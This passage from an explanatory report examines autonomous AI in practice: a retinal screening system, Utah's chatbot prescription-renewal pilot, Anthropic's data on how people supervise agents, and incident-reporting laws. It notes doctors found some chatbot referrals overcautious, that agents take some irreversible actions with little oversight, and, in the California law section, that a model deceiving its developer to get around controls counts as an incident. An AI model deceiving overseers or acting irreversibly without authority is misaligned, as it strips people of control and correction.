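The system also can't do everything a specialist does during an eye examination. In the trial it didn't flag six people with a feature that can indicate glaucoma, or 13 with possible early signs of another eye disease. It wasn't designed to look for either, and the researchers caution against reading much into such small numbers. But a specialist might have noticed these signs, much as metro drivers did useful jobs that nobody had listed.

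Two other decisions made the system easier to trust. The company locked the software before the trial, so the results apply to the version that the FDA authorised, whereas robotaxi companies keep changing their software. The company also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This is sensible because a family doctor who can't read the photographs can't catch the system's mistakes.

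The system is now called LumineticsCore and sends its result straight to the patient's medical record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. The FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of another competitor, with more than 1,200 patients, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

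LumineticsCore's maker has reported that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but a clinic can own the equipment and hardly use it. Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for this kind of AI screening. The database didn't include every patient, but use was clearly very low for a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

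The screening seems to have caused little public argument. This is only weak evidence that people accept diagnosis by AI, because few have encountered it and some who have may think of it as just another camera. Metro passengers who never noticed that their train had no driver are a similar case.

### Prescriptions by chatbot

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions through a chatbot under a Utah law that lets the state temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the chatbot to renew a patient's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192, which includes vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners. The chatbot may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

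To renew a prescription through Doctronic's chatbot, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The chatbot then asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a Doctronic doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

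Doctors' checks diminish in stages, rather as the Yokohama railway moved from drivers to attendants to empty trains. A company called Nolla Health has a similar schedule for acne treatments, described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

| What the doctor does | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: acne treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
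| Reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients, daily |
| Reviews only a sample | 5–10% a month | Weekly |

Seven months into its Utah pilot, Doctronic's chatbot was still in the first stage, in which a doctor approves every prescription renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage, although the agreement requires a review of all of them. If the chatbot made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 200, a doctor who competently reviewed 1,000 renewals would almost certainly find some of the mistakes, but one who reviewed 100 would have a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing none. The third stage could miss mistakes for the same reason in any month when few people use the service.

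### What the first five months showed

The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the doctors' verdicts:

- They agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results.
- They agreed with 69% of the cases it passed to them, and considered the other 31% overcautious.

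A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the chatbot about as often as they agreed with each other.

The results are encouraging, but the doctors worked with Doctronic, and two doctors can agree and both be wrong. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz has said the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. That would help patients whose requests it needlessly held back, but the first-stage results would then describe a version that patients no longer use.

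About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely.

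The first stage is too small to rule out rare harm. If 250 patients finished it without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%. The same calculation shows why a robotaxi fleet needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is safe on deaths. Another 1,000 patients without serious harm would lower the limit to about 0.24%, or one patient in 400, but even that rate would be alarming for a service intended to renew millions of prescriptions. And because a doctor approves every first-stage renewal, a clean record would be partly due to the doctors.

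### The doctors' objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the programme's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without that judgement, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

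The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first stage. A better answer is that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. Doctronic argued in its proposal that doctors often renew a prescription without speaking to the patient, and the state made a similar comparison in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

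This test is similar to the French rule that a new railway must be at least as safe as existing ones. The chatbot may do well by that standard, since it asks more questions than a busy doctor who just signs a form. But the patient's own doctor may have years of records to consult. The state has since tightened its requirements on health records and continuity of care, which suggests that officials thought this objection had some merit.

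The board also objected to how the state had made the decision. Its members learned about the programme only after it had started. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, summed up the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it". None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor, although the state says it consulted practising doctors before the launch. The state has since set up a working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

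One of two legal questions that are still awkward is who pays if the chatbot harms somebody. The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about how far Doctronic would be accountable, and the state later had the terms clarified. Patients would have been better off with a plain promise like the one made for the eye system.

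The other question is whether Utah can allow this. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and the FDA regulates AI that acts as a medical device. Doctronic's executives consider their chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So the eye system had to pass a trial of 900 people before it could work alone, while the chatbot could do so after doctors had checked 1,250 patients' renewals, with most of the checks made after the drugs had gone out.

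Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. Utah's programme has already grown, but through new agreements rather than quiet changes to the old one. Legion Health, for example, has a renewal scheme with much stricter limits. The Utah Department of Commerce lists pregnancy, suicidal thoughts and signs of mania as hard stops, and the scheme excludes antipsychotics.

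Nolla's AI issues first prescriptions, which Doctronic's isn't allowed to do. But it can prescribe only creams and similar treatments for acne that isn't severe, and it has to choose from a preapproved list. The number of decisions an AI takes over from a doctor is a poor measure of the risk. A poorly chosen acne cream is likely to do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so Nolla's shorter period of full review is defensible.

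### How people supervise their own agents

Outside medicine, people who use AI agents mostly decide for themselves how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users supervise agents, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Part of the study covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings.

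| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. In the first row, newer users have had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. As people gain experience, they stop checking each step but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But users who don't approve each action can't block a mistake before it happens and have to interrupt instead, so the increase could simply mean that more mistakes get far enough to need an interruption.

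The comparison also exaggerates how much experience changes people. Users who distrust the agent probably give up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group contains a larger share of people who liked it from the start. Robotaxi riders are self-selected in the same way.

Most unsupervised work is short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that users were giving the agent more freedom and harder work, in addition to any improvement in the models.

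Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic's AI classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so at least a quarter of them probably involved no one.

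An agent takes many actions per task, so the chance that a task includes an irreversible action can be much higher than 0.8%. If irreversible actions occurred at random, a task of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers, so that most tasks have none and a few have many.

People were also less involved in the harder work. They had some part in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Checking every step of a long task is tedious, so people tend to supervise less where mistakes are hardest to spot.

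Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic says it is an open question whether other fields will adopt agents in the same way, since checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, which could slow the growth of trust. The company also opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. Its data give some support to that view, but it has a commercial interest in the question because it sells the agents.

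All of these figures describe people who chose to use an agent or companies that chose to build one. They leave out bystanders, such as customers who receive an agent's email or whose medical records it retrieves. A programmer who turns off approvals for a hobby project risks their own time, but an insurance company that does the same for claims risks other people's money.

### What polls ask about medical AI

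Patients are more open to AI in some tasks than in others. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 US adults how they would feel if their health care provider relied on AI for tasks such as diagnosing disease and recommending treatments. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable and 39% said they would be comfortable. But 65% would want AI used in their skin cancer screening, while 79% wouldn't want to use an AI chatbot if they were seeking mental health support.

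That poll was taken only about two weeks after ChatGPT's public release, so its percentages are less likely to have lasted than the contrast between tasks. People were most willing to accept AI for a narrow job with a clear answer, which is also the kind of job the FDA authorised it to do first.

The wording also left a person in charge, because it asked about a provider who relies on AI. Europeans were much keener on driverless trains with an attendant than on trains with no staff, so a question about AI with no doctor might get a very different answer. A better poll would describe and ask separately about each of Utah's three stages, in which a doctor approves each prescription, reviews each one afterwards, or reviews only a sample. A poll could describe the same three levels of review for an agent that pays benefits or approves loans.

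Even a well-worded poll would measure acceptability rather than acceptance. Polls may be more useful for learning what people want from the authorities. In a UK survey published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 88% said it was important for governments or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

### Who has to hear about a failure

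A regulator can't stop a dangerous product if nobody reports the danger. The maker of a medical device such as the eye system has to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days. Doctronic has to send Utah monthly reports and tell it about complaints and any harm it learns of. For AI in general, the main European and US state laws cover different companies and different kinds of harm:

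| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for listed uses, such as credit scoring | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Developers | Serious incidents and possible fixes | Without undue delay |
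| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The rules in the first row were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027.

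California's law has been in force since January 2026, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows that such a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

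An agent could delete a company's database or pay 1,000 wrong invoices and still fall well below that threshold. The federal rules on robotaxi crashes have a similar gap. Minor failures happen often enough to give regulators early warning, but mostly nobody has to report them. Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries of the reports it receives.

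Reporting an incident is also different from investigating it. No country appears to have a body that investigates AI incidents as Japan's transport safety board investigates transport accidents. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the provider investigates its own incident, although the authorities can demand information and order changes. The American and British government institutes that test AI models study the models' capabilities but don't have an accident investigator's powers.

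The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is probably the nearest substitute. The commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

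So an existing regulator can force AI companies to hand over evidence without a new law. But the commission is looking for breaches of consumer protection law, and a company that expects a penalty has good reason to answer cautiously, through its lawyers. Yokohama's investigators, who weren't there to assign blame, probably got franker answers. An inquiry like the commission's could also end in a settlement without any explanation of how a failure happened, so other companies could repeat it.

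### Does the transport lesson carry over?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes could have serious consequences, because users and regulators will want proof of reliability and organisations take years to change how they work. Self-driving cars are one of their examples. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

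Others worry that software can spread before the public can notice or refuse it. In 1980, the philosopher David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, it is hard to control because too many people depend on it. Mello's warning about scope creep is a modern version of this argument.

The eye system mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but it supports their point about organisations more than their point about proof. It was proven and authorised in 2018, yet hardly anyone used it for the next five years. Clinics had to buy cameras, train staff and find a way to get paid for the test, which had no dedicated US billing code until 2021. Driverless metros also spread slowly for their first few decades.

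Utah offers evidence for both sides of the argument over whether institutions will slow the adoption of autonomous AI. Doctronic spent at least seven months on a stage meant for 250 patients. But the state removed a century-old barrier by signing an agreement, and the board that licenses doctors learned about it from the news. Institutions slow adoption only if the people running them want to, and officials who hope to attract AI companies may not want to.

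Programming agents are the best evidence for the other side. No one needs a permit to use them, and Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A robotaxi company could not grow that fast because it would first have to build the cars and persuade a regulator.

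Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that agents spread fastest in programming because mistakes there are easy to catch, and that medicine, finance and customer service each made up only a few per cent of the actions Anthropic counted. That reply is fair for early 2026, but it depends on companies waiting for proof even when someone else bears the loss from a mistake. A company will fix an agent that loses it money through wrong payments, but it has much less reason to check for wrongly refused refunds, which may save it money.

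The record of driverless transport also depended on people seeing the failures. Firefighters, school bus cameras and a passing motorist helped expose robotaxis' faults. A customer whose claim an agent wrongly rejects sees only the rejection, and may never learn that no person read the claim. Even the model's supplier may not know what an agent has done. Anthropic found agents that appeared to be trading cryptocurrency with little human direction, but couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

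Hospitals would be a good place to test the two views, because their clinical work needs a licence and their billing doesn't. If the demand for reliability is what slows AI down, agents should spread slowly both on the wards and in the billing office, where mistakes can also be expensive for patients. If the need for permission is what slows it down, agents should take over billing years before they take over work on the wards.
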